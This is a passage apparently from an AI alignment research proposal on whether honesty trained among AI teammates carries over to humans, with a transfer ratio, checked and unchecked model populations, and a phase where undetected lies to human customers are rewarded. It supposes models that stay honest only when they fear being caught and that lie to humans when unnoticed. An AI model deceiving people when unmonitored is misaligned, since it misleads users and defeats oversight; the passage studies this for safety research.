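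$$T=\frac{H_{\text{team}}-H_{\text{alone}}}{A_{\text{team}}-A_{\text{alone}}}.$$

If team training raises honesty with AIs from 40% to 80% and honesty with humans from 60% to 70%, $T$ is 0.25. A value near 1 would support the hope that team training produces a general habit of honesty, and a value near zero would mean that the gain did not extend to humans. The measure is useful only if team training makes the model clearly more honest with unfamiliar AIs.

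The mixed team would show whether counting one human's outcome makes agents honest with other humans. The checked population needs an extra comparison, because its models may stay honest only when the promise that nobody will check is unconvincing. The researchers could test this by varying how believable the promise is. If honesty falls sharply as the promise becomes more convincing, the perceived risk of getting caught probably kept the models honest.

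So far the AI team has had no chance to learn that lying to humans can be rewarded. In a second phase, the researchers would give every population work with human customers in which unnoticed lies raise the reward, and would repeat the test at regular intervals. If honesty is a single habit, honesty with AIs and honesty with humans should both decline or both stay high. If selection can separate the two, honesty with humans should fall while honesty with AIs stays high.

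During this phase, the researchers could also measure the models' self-other overlap with AI partners and with human partners separately, without training on it. The forum post *alignment ideas inspired by human virtue development* suggests treating overlap that emerges without direct training as one sign of successful alignment, and warns that games mixing cooperation with competition favour in-group bias. If a model's overlap with humans began to shrink before it started lying to them, developers would be warned without having to catch a lie.
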